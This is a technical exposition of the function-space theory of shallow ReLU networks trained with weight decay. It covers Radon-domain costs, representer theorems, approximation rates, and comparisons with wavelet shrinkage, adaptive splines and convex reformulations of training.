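With three inputs, K is simply a second derivative divided by −8π², which makes it possible to work through an example by hand. Let f be the smooth bump (1 − ‖x‖²)² inside the unit ball and zero outside. Its integral over a plane at distance |t| < 1 from the centre is π(1 − t²)³/3. Four derivatives and the factor −1/(8π²) give

a = (15t² − 3)/π for |t| < 1,

plus a spike of size −2/π at t = 1 and at t = −1, the same in every direction. At the centre of the ball, the weights of all the creases through that point add up to −3/π times 4π, the area of the sphere of directions. The result, −12, is indeed the Laplacian of f there. Outside the ball, the spikes cancel the rest exactly. The integral of |a| is about 46.3, the path norm that Ongie and colleagues computed for this bump.

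Filtering the Radon transform of a single neuron and differentiating twice in t gives a single spike. Parhi and Nowak show this for max(0, x1) with the Fourier slice theorem, by which the Fourier transform of Rf(α, t) in t equals the d-dimensional Fourier transform of f along the line in direction α. The neuron does not vary in x2, …, xd, so its Fourier transform is zero except on the first axis, and the filtered Radon transform is zero for every α except the two directions of that axis. Along the axis, the filter cancels the factor 1/|ω|^(d−1) and leaves max(0, t), whose second derivative is a spike.

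A general neuron gives a spike of size v·‖w‖ at the direction w/‖w‖ and the offset b/‖w‖. The formula splits this spike into two halves, one for each of the two ways to describe the same hyperplane. If no two neurons share a crease, the absolute sizes of the spikes add up to the path norm, as in the one-input case. When d = 1, a hyperplane is a point, the Radon transform is the function itself, and the construction reduces to ∫|f″|.

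### The cost of a function

Ongie and colleagues proved that, for networks with an unpenalised skip connection and unpenalised biases, the representation cost of any function equals the total absolute size of ∂²/∂t² K Rf. They define this size through integrals against smooth test functions, because these derivatives exist only as spikes when the function is piecewise linear. The cost is finite only if the function's slope is bounded.

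Let C be a function's cost with a skip connection, and let G be the length of its average gradient far from the origin. With one input, the cost without a skip connection always equals the larger of C and 2G. With many inputs, it can be greater than that, but it is at most C + 2G. The function |x1| + x2 reaches this upper bound. It has C = 2 and G = 1, so the bound is 4. Without a skip connection, the network needs two neurons for |x1| and two more for x2. Each pair has a path norm of 2, so the cost is 4.

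Ongie and colleagues also concluded that no kernel method has this norm. A kernel method, such as a smoothing spline, uses a norm that comes from an inner product, and every such norm satisfies ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖². For f = max(0, x1) and g = max(0, x2), f and g each have norm 1, while f + g and f − g each have norm 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4. Training a shallow network with weight decay to a global minimiser therefore differs from kernel regression with any kernel.

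### The representer theorem with many inputs

Ongie and colleagues measured the cost of a given function but did not study the fitting of data. Parhi and Nowak did so in their 2021 representer theorem, whose one-input case gives a spline with at most N − 2 knots. Suppose that the loss is strictly convex and that the N data points do not all lie on one hyperplane. Among all functions with finite cost, some minimiser of

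loss on the data + λ · (total absolute size of ∂²/∂t² K Rf)

is a shallow ReLU network with a skip connection c·x + c0 and at most N − d − 1 neurons. The functions with zero cost are now those of the form c·x + c0, which have d + 1 free coefficients, and these account for the skip connection and for the subtraction of d + 1. With 1,000 data points and 20 inputs, 979 neurons are enough. A network at least that wide, trained with weight decay to a global minimiser, solves the problem over all functions.

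The solution need not be unique, even with only four data points at the corners of a square. Let the target be 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The bound allows one neuron, and both max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and x1 − max(0, x1 − x2) fit the data with a path norm of √2. The second function equals the smaller of x1 and x2. The two creases run along the two diagonals of the square, and at the centre the first function is 0 and the second is 0.5.

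No network fits the data with a smaller path norm. The combination f(0, 0) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(1, 1) equals 1 for the data and 0 for every skip connection. For a neuron with path norm 1, the combination has absolute value at most 1/√2, and only the two creases above reach that bound. The path norm must therefore be at least √2, and the solutions are exactly the weighted averages of the two functions. With one input, ties arose because knots could slide or split between neighbouring data points, whereas here two solutions bend in perpendicular directions.

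In general the solutions form a closed convex set, and those that are not averages of other solutions have fewer than N neurons.

Earlier results on choosing atoms from a continuous dictionary assumed that the set of atoms was compact, which guarantees that a minimiser exists. Here the set is not compact because biases can be any real number, so Parhi and Nowak had to prove existence separately. Their theorem also covers measurements other than point values, such as averages of the function over regions. This makes the problem similar to compressed sensing, with a function in place of the unknown vector.

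The theorem extends to neurons max(0, w·x − b)^(m−1) for any integer m ≥ 2. The second derivative in t becomes the m-th derivative, and the matching penalty on a neuron becomes v² + ‖w‖^(2m−2), which is ordinary weight decay only when m = 2. Parhi and Nowak call these networks ridge splines.

### Ridgelets, grids and radial atoms

Ridgelets are the closest relatives of this theory among wavelet methods. Murata, Rubin and Candès proposed them independently in the 1990s, Candès in his 1998 dissertation. A ridgelet applies a wavelet ψ along one direction:

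ψ((u·x − b)/a),

where the unit vector u is the direction, b the position and a the width. With two inputs and the Haar wavelet, a ridgelet is 1 on a strip of the plane, −1 on the next strip and 0 elsewhere. Its coefficient is the integral of f over the first strip minus the integral over the second. Since a ridgelet is constant on each hyperplane perpendicular to u, this is the ordinary wavelet coefficient of Rf(u, t), viewed as a function of t.

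Ridgelets and neurons thus have the same geometry, but their atoms and coefficients are determined differently. In a ridgelet expansion, the directions, positions and widths are fixed in advance, and each coefficient is computed as an integral of f, which requires knowing f everywhere. A network is trained on only N values, and training chooses its directions and biases along with the coefficients. If a ridgelet expansion has 16 evenly spaced directions in the plane, it needs many ridgelets to represent a crease that falls between two of them, whereas training can rotate a neuron to the exact angle.

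The usual extensions of splines and wavelets to many inputs multiply one-input atoms together, one for each coordinate, on a grid. With ten atoms per input, this gives 10^d atoms for d inputs. Parhi (2022), in *On Ridge Splines, Neural Networks, and Variational Problems in Radon-Domain BV Spaces*, puts the practical limit at about ten inputs. These constructions also handle slanted creases badly, because a local atom can describe a crease only in its own neighbourhood. If we divide the unit cube into small cubes of side 1/16, a crease along a diagonal hyperplane through the middle crosses on the order of 16^(d−1) of them. For 11 inputs, that is about a trillion, while a single neuron reproduces the crease exactly.

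Polyharmonic splines need no grid. They use one radially symmetric atom centred on each data point, plus a polynomial. Unlike ridge splines, they are not piecewise polynomials.

Local atoms represent a local feature more efficiently than neurons do. A single product of one-input bumps is zero outside a small box, but every neuron extends to infinity, so a network has to build the same bump from neurons that cancel everywhere else. Ongie and colleagues proved that scaling a function's width by ε < 1 without changing its height multiplies its norm by 1/ε. The three-input bump above therefore has a norm of about 463 when its radius is 0.1. This growth is useful for fitting data, because if narrow spikes had small norms, the least-norm interpolant would be a set of spikes on the data points.

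### How many neurons a function needs

A variation space consists of all combinations of atoms from a dictionary whose coefficients have a finite sum of absolute values. Apart from the skip connection, the functions of finite Radon cost form the variation space of the neuron dictionary. A random choice of K neurons gives an error of order 1/√K, the same rate as for K orthonormal atoms, although the earlier argument does not apply because neurons are not orthogonal.

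Suppose f is a network on the unit ball with a path norm of M and any number of neurons, each with unit input weights. Using the skip connection, we can flip neurons so that every bias is at least 0, and then no neuron exceeds 1 on the ball. We pick a neuron at random with probability |v|/M, where v is its output weight, and multiply it by M and the sign of v. The expected value of this random function is f. Its values never exceed M in absolute value, so at every x its expected squared distance from f is at most M². Averaging K independent picks divides this bound by K, so the expected mean squared error is at most M²/K, and at least one set of K picks has a root-mean-square error of at most M/√K.

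For M = 10, a network of 10,000 neurons achieves an error of 0.1, and the bound is the same for 2 inputs and for 2,000. The smaller network also has a path norm of at most M. The argument shows that a good set of neurons exists, but it does not show whether gradient descent finds it.

Pisier wrote down this technique in 1981 and credited it to Maurey. Jones later found a deterministic version that adds one atom at a time. In 1993 Barron used Maurey's technique to prove that networks of sigmoid units achieve the K^(−1/2) rate for functions whose Fourier transforms decay fast enough.

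Later work improved the rate by using the fact that neurons with similar directions and biases compute nearly the same function. If we sort similar neurons into K groups and sample from each, the random error depends only on differences within groups. The best error for ReLU networks with K neurons and d inputs is then at most of order K^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). This is K^(−2) with one input, K^(−1) with three and about K^(−0.515) with a hundred, so the gain almost disappears as the number of inputs grows.

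### Functions the class favours and excludes

The rate is the same in every dimension only for functions of finite representation cost, and that condition becomes stricter with every added input. The result is therefore not a full escape from the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the number of atoms or samples that most methods need as inputs are added.

Donoho used the term "mixed variation" in 2000 for classes of this kind, which contain both functions that vary strongly in one or a few directions and functions that vary gently in all directions. The penalty for a zigzag along a single direction is the total change in its slope, whatever the number of inputs. For example, the tent function max(0, 1 − |x|) of one input has a penalty of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and so does max(0, 1 − |w·x|) with a unit vector w, for 2 or 2,000 inputs.

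The two-input pyramid max(0, 1 − |x1| − |x2|) has infinite representation cost. Inside its diamond-shaped base it equals 1 − |x1| − |x2|, which a network with two neurons reproduces with a path norm of 4. But the pyramid's creases stop at the edge of the base, while a neuron's crease is an infinite line. Ongie and colleagues proved that, with two or more inputs, almost every continuous piecewise linear function that vanishes outside a bounded region has infinite representation cost. Their proof does not rule out exceptions, but they know of none. Networks can still approximate the pyramid as closely as we like, but their path norms grow without limit as the error shrinks.

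Smooth functions can have finite cost, but the smoothness required depends on the number of inputs, d. For odd d, Ongie and colleagues proved that the cost is finite if the function and all its derivatives up to order d + 1 are absolutely integrable. The bump (1 − ‖x‖²)^k, set to zero outside the unit ball, has finite cost exactly when k is at least (d + 1)/2. With k = 2, its cost is 46.3 for three inputs and infinite for five. The bump exp(−1/(1 − ‖x‖²)), also set to zero outside the unit ball, has finite cost for every odd d from three upwards.

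The rate K^(−1/2) thus comes from restricting the class of functions. Even within that class, M in the error bound can grow with d. Ongie and colleagues found that bumps with k = (d + 1)/2 + 2 have a cost between d(d + 5) and 2d(d + 5).

Parhi and Nowak argue that the class suits data with low-dimensional structure, where there are many inputs but the output depends on only a few unknown directions in the input space, because training can turn the neurons towards those directions. If a function varies strongly in every direction, no method can avoid the curse of dimensionality.

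### Interpolation as the data become denser

The Maurey argument bounds the error in terms of the number of neurons. Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, studied how the error falls as the number of exact data points grows. They take inputs from the unit ball and measure the density of the data by the fill distance h, the largest distance from any point of the ball to the nearest data point.

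They also change the penalty. A neuron with unit input weights, bias t and output weight v costs

|v|·(1 − t)^((d+2)/4)

instead of |v|. With a bias near 1, a neuron is nonzero only on a small cap at the edge of the ball, and the weight makes such neurons cheap. With ten inputs, a neuron with bias 0.9 costs a thousandth as much as a neuron with bias 0. DeVore, Nowak, Parhi and Siegel introduced this weighting for ReLU networks in 2025. There is no free skip connection, so even a linear function has a cost. The results therefore describe a modified form of weight decay.

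For ReLU networks, Li and colleagues proved that once h is small enough, every interpolant of least weighted norm has a root-mean-square error of at most a constant times h^(3/4) times the weighted norm of the target. To prove this, they divide the ball into small cells and, in each cell, reconstruct a function as a linear polynomial from nearby data values. The difference between the target and the interpolant is zero at the data points, so its reconstruction is zero too. The reconstruction is exact for any neuron whose crease stays away from the cell, so errors arise only in cells near creases. Adding these errors over all neurons gives the bound. The same rate holds for any interpolating network whose weighted norm is at most a fixed multiple of the target's, so training need not reach the exact minimum.

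The exponent 3/4 cannot be improved if every data point is at least κh from the edge of the ball, for some fixed κ > 0. Li and colleagues take a single neuron whose cap has height δ = κh/2, which fits between the data and the edge. The neuron is zero at every data point, so the least-norm interpolant is the zero function and the error is the neuron itself. On the cap, the neuron's values are of order δ and the cap's volume is of order δ^((d+1)/2), so the neuron's root-mean-square size is of order δ^(1+(d+1)/4). Dividing by its weighted norm, δ^((d+2)/4), leaves δ^(3/4), which does not depend on the number of inputs d. The best rate for data closer to the edge is an open question.

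The weight therefore makes the error bound worse. Without it, the same proof gives a bound of h^(3/2) for the ordinary variation space, because the norm no longer counts neurons at the edge for less, and the largest errors come from creases in the interior.

In return, the weighted class is larger. Li and colleagues give a one-input example, a function with knots at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, where the slope increases by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The function never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, but its slope grows without limit near x = 1. Its unweighted norm is infinite and its weighted norm is at most about 0.90. K neurons still achieve the rate K^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) for this larger class. DeVore and co-workers proved this for ReLU networks, and Li and colleagues extended it to powers of the ReLU.

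The exponent 3/4 does not depend on d, but the number of data points needed to reach a given h does, because filling a d-dimensional ball to within h takes on the order of h^(−d) points. Halving the error bound means shrinking h by a factor of about 2.5, which with ten inputs takes about 10,000 times as many points.

Li and colleagues also asked when fast convergence proves that the target belongs to the weighted class. They consider data sets whose fill distances h shrink geometrically, and assume that two successive interpolants together have at most on the order of h^(−ν) neurons. They also limit how similar the neurons can be, because two nearly identical neurons with large opposite weights can almost cancel. If each neuron is scaled to have weighted cost 1 and the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between neurons is at least of order h^(2η), then an error of order h^β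 with β > ν/2 + η proves that the target is in the class. When there are as many neurons as evenly spread data points, ν equals d, so the error must fall faster than h^(d/2). The forward theorem guarantees only h^(3/4), so with two or more inputs, the interpolants of many functions in the class may converge too slowly to meet this condition.

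## Noisy data from a function that is smooth in some places and rough in others

Any method that fits noisy data has to separate the wiggles of the signal from the wiggles of the noise. This is hardest when the signal is smooth in one region and rough in another. A standard test signal for this case is the Doppler function,

f(x) = √(x(1 − x)) · sin(2.1π/(x + 0.05)), for x between 0 and 1.

The Doppler function completes 20 cycles between x = 0 and x = 1, and they get longer from left to right. The first ends at x = 0.0025 and the tenth at about x = 0.045. The last runs from x = 0.475 to x = 1 and is 210 times as long as the first. Out of 1,000 evenly spaced samples, two or three fall in the first cycle and 525 in the last.

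### One smoothing level for the whole curve

The smoothing spline, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ·∫(f″)², handles this signal badly. Suppose the data contain a sine wave of period P, and the spline keeps a fraction c of its height. With N samples, the misfit is proportional to N(1 − c)² and the penalty to λ·c²·(2π/P)⁴. Their sum is smallest at

c = 1/(1 + (P0/P)⁴), where P0 = 2π·(λ/N)^(1/4).

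A wave of period P0 loses half its height, much longer waves pass almost unchanged, and much shorter ones nearly vanish. This cut-off is the same everywhere except near the ends of the interval.

The period of the Doppler function is about 0.0095 near x = 0.05 and 0.29 near x = 0.5. With 1,000 samples, a spline with a cut-off of P0 = 0.0042 keeps 96% of the height of the fast wave but leaves about 39% of the noise variance in the fitted curve, spread equally over the slow and fast parts. A cut-off of 0.128 keeps 96% of the height of the slow wave and only 1.3% of the noise variance, but it removes the fast wave. A compromise of 0.021 still leaves 8% of the noise variance and keeps only 4% of the height of the fast wave.

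Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, show the same effect in plots. They took noisy samples of a piecewise linear function that oscillates quickly in some regions and slowly in others. The cubic smoothing spline flattened the fast oscillations when λ was large and followed the noise in the slow regions when λ was small. A shallow ReLU network trained with weight decay fitted both kinds of region well. They adjusted λ by hand to bring out the contrast, so the plots do not measure the size of the effect.

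For a fixed λ, the smoothing spline is a linear estimator, meaning that each fitted value is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights that depend on the sample locations but not on the measurements themselves. Kernel regression and networks in the kernel regime are also linear in this sense.

### Wavelet shrinkage

Wavelet shrinkage, which David Donoho and Iain Johnstone developed around 1990, has three steps.

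1. Transform the N samples into N coefficients in an orthonormal wavelet basis.
2. Soft-threshold the coefficients. A coefficient c becomes c − t if it is above t, c + t if it is below −t, and 0 otherwise.
3. Invert the transform to get the estimated signal.

Suppose the true signal is (6, 6, 2, 2) and the noisy samples are (6.5, 5.9, 1.8, 2.2). In the Haar basis for four samples, the true coefficients are 8, 4, 0 and 0, and the noisy ones are 8.2, 4.2, 0.42 and −0.28. Practitioners usually leave the coefficient of the overall average alone. Soft-thresholding the other three with t = 0.5 gives 3.7, 0 and 0, and inverting the transform gives (5.95, 5.95, 2.25, 2.25). The sum of squared errors falls from 0.34 to 0.13. Soft-thresholding also shrinks coefficients that carry signal. Here it moved the second one from 4.2 to 3.7, slightly further from the true value of 4.

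The method works because an orthonormal transform treats signal and noise differently. Independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in the samples becomes independent Gaussian noise of the same size in every coefficient. The signal goes mostly into a few large coefficients. The usual threshold is

t = σ·√(2 ln N),

which is just above the largest value that N pure-noise coefficients typically reach. For N = 1,024 and σ = 0.1, it is 0.37, and there is only about an 18% chance that any of 1,024 pure-noise coefficients exceeds it. If σ is unknown, the median absolute value of the coefficients of the narrowest wavelets, divided by 0.6745, is a good estimate, because nearly all of those coefficients are noise.

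Soft-thresholding also solves an ℓ1 problem. Parhi (2022), in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Radon-Domain Total Variation*, writes wavelet shrinkage as minimising the squared error plus λ times the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. In an orthonormal basis, each coefficient can be found separately, as the a that minimises (c − a)² + λ|a|, where c is the measured value. For positive a, the derivative is zero at a = c − λ/2. If c lies between −λ/2 and λ/2, the minimum is at a = 0. The solution is therefore soft-thresholding with t = λ/2. With the squared penalty λa², the solution would be c/(1 + λ), which scales every coefficient by the same factor and sets none to zero.

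For the Doppler function, the narrow wavelets on the left have large coefficients and stay in the estimate, while those on the right have coefficients close to zero and are removed. The estimate therefore contains fine detail only where the function oscillates quickly. *Minimax Estimation via Wavelet Shrinkage* (Donoho and Johnstone, 1998) describes the result as a kernel method whose kernel changes shape and width from point to point in response to the data.

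They use smoother wavelets than Haar's. A wavelet with m vanishing moments integrates to zero against every polynomial of degree below m, so its coefficient is zero wherever the signal is such a polynomial. Haar's wavelet has m = 1, so its coefficients are guaranteed to be zero only on constant stretches. Wavelets with m = 2 or more also have zero coefficients on sloped straight stretches, so they suit signals made of straight pieces.

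### Why linear estimators fall behind

A list of coefficients shows where linear methods lose. Suppose that one of 1,024 coefficients is 2 or −2, at an unknown position, and that the rest are zero. Each measured value has noise with σ = 0.1. Because the position and the sign could be anything, the linear method with the smallest worst-case error multiplies all the measured values by the same factor c. Its expected squared error is

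1,024 · 0.01 · c² + 4 · (1 − c)²,

which is smallest at c = 0.28, where it equals 2.9. Soft-thresholding at 0.37 has an expected squared error of about 0.15. Nearly all of this comes from shrinking the one large coefficient.

The linear method gains nothing from sparsity. Its error would still be 2.9 if all 1,024 coefficients were 0.0625 in absolute value, which gives the same sum of squares. The survey *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) covers the general theory. Pinsker showed in 1980 that the best linear method is asymptotically as good as any method when the possible signals fill an ellipsoid, for instance all functions whose squared curvature ∫(f″)² stays below some limit. Donoho, Liu and MacGibbon extended this result in 1990, up to a small constant factor, to quadratically convex sets, in which the squares of the coefficients form a convex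 set. Linear methods can fail on other sets, such as the ℓ1 unit ball. It is not quadratically convex because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (0.71, 0.71), whose squared entries are the averages of theirs.

Donoho and Johnstone proved the corresponding result for functions. They use classes with two main indices: s, roughly the number of derivatives, and p, which governs how the class averages roughness over the interval. A p below 2 admits functions that have most of their roughness in a small region. In such a class, the worst-case mean squared error of the best possible method falls like N^(−r) and that of the best linear method like N^(−r′), with

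r = 2s/(2s + 1) and r′ = (2s − Δ)/(2s + 1 − Δ), where Δ = 2/p − 1.

At p = 2, the best method and the best linear method have the same exponent. For functions with finite total variation, which may have jumps, s = 1 and p = 1, and the best method achieves the rate N^(−2/3), while the best linear method achieves N^(−1/2). For functions whose slope has finite total variation, s = 2 and p = 1, and the rates are N^(−4/5) for the best method and N^(−3/4) for the best linear one. With suitable thresholds, wavelet shrinkage comes close to the best method's rate in all these classes.

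The Doppler function is a borderline example. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) calculate in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* that it behaves like −840π·x^(3/2) near x = 0. Its second derivative there is proportional to 1/√x, which has a finite integral, so the slope has finite total variation. The square of the second derivative is proportional to 1/x, so ∫(f″)² is infinite.

### Splines that put their knots where the data need them

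A cubic smoothing spline has a knot at every data point. Mammen and van de Geer (1997), in *Locally Adaptive Regression Splines*, replaced its penalty with a total variation penalty. The piecewise linear version minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ·∫|f″|, the penalty that weight decay induces in a one-input network. They showed that the solutions are least-squares splines whose knots the data determine, and proposed an algorithm that adds and deletes knots one at a time.

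As oscillations speed up, the squared curvature penalty grows much more than the total variation penalty. A sine wave of height A and period P has a total slope change of 8πA/P and a squared curvature of 8π⁴A²/P³ per cycle, so halving the period doubles the first and multiplies the second by eight. If we treat the cycles of the Doppler function as sine waves, a cycle near x = 0.05 has about 5,000 times as much squared curvature as one near x = 0.5, but only 13 times as much total slope change. A total variation penalty strong enough to remove noise in the slow part can therefore leave much of the fast part in place.

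Locally adaptive linear splines and wavelet shrinkage both reach the rate N^(−4/5) for functions whose slope has finite total variation. The smoothing spline reaches N^(−3/4) up to logarithmic factors, which is about the best a linear method can do. For the smaller class of functions with finite squared curvature, Parhi lists all three methods at N^(−4/5). By the spline theorem, a one-input network at the global minimiser has the same rates as the locally adaptive spline, so it matches the older nonlinear methods but doesn't improve on them.

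### Rates with many inputs

With d inputs, Parhi and Nowak consider functions on the unit ball whose representation cost is at most C, and N noisy samples with Gaussian noise. They proved that a shallow network minimising the squared error subject to the same limit on its cost has a mean squared error of order

N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithmic factors, and that no method has a better worst-case rate. The exponent is 4/5 for one input and approaches 1/2 as d grows. For linear estimators they proved a lower bound of order N^(−3/(d+3)), whose exponent is 3/4 for one input and approaches zero.

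A short calculation shows where the exponents come from. The best network with K neurons has a squared error of order K^(−(d+3)/d), the square of the approximation rate for this class. Fitting K neurons to N noisy values adds an error of order K/N. The two are equal when K = N^(d/(2d+3)), and the error is then N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)). (The proof of Parhi and Nowak is more careful and counts how many small balls are needed to cover the class.)

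A linear estimator has to choose its atoms before it sees the measured values. Suppose it fits a linear function in each of K cells of width h = K^(−1/d). Where a crease crosses a cell, the fit is off by order h, and these cells make up a fraction of order h of the ball. The squared error is then of order h³ = K^(−3/d). Setting this equal to the error from noise, which is of order K/N, gives N^(−3/(d+3)), the rate in the lower bound. Trained neurons can move their creases to match the function's, which reduces the squared approximation error by a factor of K.

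For N = 10,000, the rates give the following mean squared errors if we ignore constants and logarithms.

| | One input | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Network at the global minimiser | 0.0006 | 0.005 |
| Best linear estimator | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Neurons or fixed atoms (K) in the calculation | 6 and 10 | 55 and 1,200 |
| Samples a linear estimator needs to match the network | 18,500 | 6 billion |

With one input and 10,000 samples, the gap between the network's error and the linear estimator's is a factor of 1.6. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so a neglected logarithmic factor could easily hide the difference. With ten inputs, the gap is a factor of 22 and widens quickly with more data, because the network needs 3.4 times as many samples to halve its error, while the linear estimator needs 20 times as many.

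Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, confirmed the network rate, with exponent (d + 3)/(2d + 3) and one logarithmic factor. Their proof doesn't require Gaussian noise, as long as large values are as rare as in a Gaussian. Their penalty is a variant of the path norm that includes the biases.

The lower bound for linear methods is a worst case over the class, and a linear method does well on some functions in it. Parhi and Nowak compared a network with a thin-plate spline, the two-input version of the smoothing spline, after tuning each by hand. Both recovered a sum of three smooth bumps. The network also recovered a triangular wave that varied along a single slanted direction, but the thin-plate spline did poorly on it.

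### What the rates leave open

These guarantees hold for a global minimiser, which training may not reach. They also require limiting the network's cost to C, the bound on the target's cost, but C is unknown in practice. An equivalent penalty weight λ exists, but it depends on C and the data, so practitioners have to find it by trial, for instance by checking the error on held-out data.

The theorems also use an error averaged over the whole domain. An estimate that is wrong by 0.2 on one hundredth of the interval adds only 0.0004 to the mean squared error, less than the 0.0006 in the table. Banerjee and Sarkar point out that a method can therefore have the best possible average error and still be badly wrong in a small region, and the rough part of a function often lies in such a region.

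Their alternative is to train a separate small network for every point x at which they want a prediction, using only the k data points nearest to x. They tested it on 1,000 samples of the Doppler function, with inputs drawn uniformly at random and noise of standard deviation 0.1, and compared it with a global network of 16 hidden units trained on all the data. In the example they plot, the global network was accurate on the right but smoothed away the oscillations to the left of about x = 0.2. The local networks, each with five hidden units, followed the fast oscillations with k = 5 but were rough in the slow part. With k = 20 they were accurate in the slow part but missed the fast oscillations. Over 50 simulated data sets, the median mean squared error was 0.003 for the local fits with k = 5 and 0.023 for the global network.

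The experiment shows that local fitting can beat a small network trained on all the data, but it provides little evidence about the networks in the theorems. A one-input network with 16 neurons has at most 16 knots, and the Doppler function has 40 turning points, so the network could not follow all of them with any choice of weights. The spline theorem applies to networks trained with weight decay that have about as many neurons as data points, here 1,000. Banerjee and Sarkar define their global fit as the network of limited size that minimises squared error alone, without weight decay.

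The shortage of knots explains only a small part of the mean squared error of 0.023. Sixteen well-placed knots could follow the function down to about x = 0.07, and missing every oscillation to the left of that adds only about 0.001 to the error. A flat line to the left of x = 0.35 would produce an error of 0.023, and the function has only three turning points to the right of that. Training may have ended far from the best 16-neuron network. Another possible cause is that the theory of Banerjee and Sarkar limits every weight to 1 in absolute value. Sixteen such neurons cannot produce a slope above 16, while the Doppler function reaches slopes of about 40 near x = 0.2.

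Banerjee and Sarkar argue that a larger global network would not help, because it would overfit the slow part. This is a real risk with unpenalized least squares, but with a total variation penalty, a wide network can have many knots on the left and few on the right, as a locally adaptive spline does. Banerjee and Sarkar accept that globally trained networks can adapt in this way when the error is averaged over the domain, but their claim concerns the error at a single point.

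Locality itself also accounts for much of the local fits' small error. Averaging five neighbouring values would leave a noise variance of 0.01/5 = 0.002, so a local method without a network might come close to an error of 0.003 wherever the function changes little between neighbours. In the paper's own simulations, local networks beat local polynomials only where the function had a more complicated shape within the neighbourhood, and elsewhere a local constant did better.

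Since no single k suits the whole curve, their full method chooses k separately at each point, using the largest neighbourhood whose estimate is statistically consistent with the estimates from all smaller ones. They proved that the squared error at a point falls like N^(−2α/(2α+d)), up to logarithmic factors. Here α, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the function is near that point, and d is the number of dimensions that the data fill, which can be smaller than the number of inputs. A function with bounded slope has α = 1, so with d = 10 and N = 10,000 the rate is 0.22. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.005 in the table, because the guarantee covers individual points and a much broader class of functions than the network theorem, but it shows that local fitting needs low-dimensional data.

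### Choosing between the methods in practice

For a signal with one input and N evenly spaced samples, wavelet shrinkage is hard to beat. The wavelet transform and its inverse take time proportional to N, and a formula gives the threshold. SureShrink, a version by Donoho and Johnstone, instead chooses thresholds by estimating the error from the data, and takes time proportional to N·log N. Wavelet shrinkage does not search over weights, so it cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

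Standard wavelet methods need evenly spaced samples and, because they rely on a grid, few inputs. Some newer ones allow unevenly spaced samples. *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (Liautaud, Gaillard and Wintenberger, 2026) presents an algorithm that updates wavelet coefficients one randomly positioned sample at a time and averages the resulting estimates. It limits the influence of very noisy samples by clipping the gradients at a level learned from the data. It doesn't require the noise level or the smoothness s of the function in advance, and its squared error falls like N^(−2s/(2s+d)) with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. This rate still gets worse as the number of inputs d grows. For s = 2, d = 10 and N = 10,000 samples, it gives 0.07.

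Locally adaptive splines work with unevenly spaced data, and their training problem is convex in the function, but they are essentially a one-input method and λ needs tuning. Networks work with scattered data and any number of inputs, and with many inputs they have the better guarantee for functions of low representation cost. However, users have to tune the width, the penalty and the training procedure.

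## Recovering a small hidden network from data, as compressed sensing recovers a sparse signal

Suppose a network with a few neurons, called the planted network, labels a data set, and a much larger network is trained on that data without access to the planted one. The representer theorems guarantee that training with weight decay has a solution with few neurons, but not that these are the planted neurons. Basis pursuit recovers every sparse vector if the measurement matrix has the null space property, so one can look for a similar condition on the training data.

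Recovery depends on where the inputs lie. On the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), infinitely many functions tie with the planted neuron 2·max(0, x − 1.5). Adding the point (1.5, 0) makes the planted neuron the only solution. The slopes between neighbouring points are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, so the function bends at only one data point.

### Training as a linear problem

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, rewrote the training of a shallow network with weight decay as a convex problem. A neuron max(0, w·x) is on at a data point if w·x is at least zero and off otherwise, and the list of these states across the data is its activation pattern. For a fixed pattern, the neuron's outputs on the data are linear in w, equal to w·x where it is on and 0 elsewhere. The number of patterns is finite, because the pattern can change only when w·x changes sign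 at some data point.

Pilanci and Ergen give the neurons biases by appending a 1 to every input. The bias then becomes an ordinary weight, and weight decay penalises it. With one input, a neuron is max(0, a·x + b) and its weight vector is (a, b). A neuron is on only at points on one side of its knot, so for data at x = 0, 1 and 2 there are six on/off patterns: on at all three points, at 0 and 1, at 0 only, at 1 and 2, at 2 only, or nowhere. It cannot be on at 1 only or at 0 and 2 only.

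Each pattern gives a block of columns in a matrix A. The block is a copy of the data, in which the row for each point where the neuron is off contains only zeros. Without the all-off pattern, whose block is zero, A has three rows and ten columns:

| Data point | On at 0, 1, 2 | On at 0, 1 | On at 0 | On at 1, 2 | On at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 1 | 0 1 | 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 0 | 1 1 | 0 0 |
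| x = 2 | 2 1 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 2 1 | 2 1 |

The planted neuron max(0, 2x − 1) is active at x = 1 and x = 2 and gives the labels y = (0, 1, 3). In the linear problem y = Aw, the vector w is (2, −1) in the fourth block and zero in the other four. Training has to find this w from three equations with ten unknowns.

Weight decay selects among the solutions. After balancing, a neuron with output weight v adds |v|·‖w‖ to the penalty, which is the length of the vector v·w. The penalty on the whole network is the sum of the lengths of these vectors, or blocks. Statisticians call this a group lasso, and it sets whole blocks to zero just as the ℓ1 norm sets single entries to zero. Two neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of output weight can merge into one without increasing the penalty, because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. Each pattern therefore needs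 at most two vectors, one for positive and one for negative output weights.

The vector in a block must also produce that block's pattern. In the fourth block, for example, (a, b) must satisfy b ≤ 0, a + b ≥ 0 and 2a + b ≥ 0. These conditions are linear, so the problem is convex. Pilanci and Ergen proved that it has the same minimum as weight-decay training if the network is wide enough, and N + 1 neurons always suffice for N data points. Splitting each solution vector into input and output weights of equal norm gives an optimal network.

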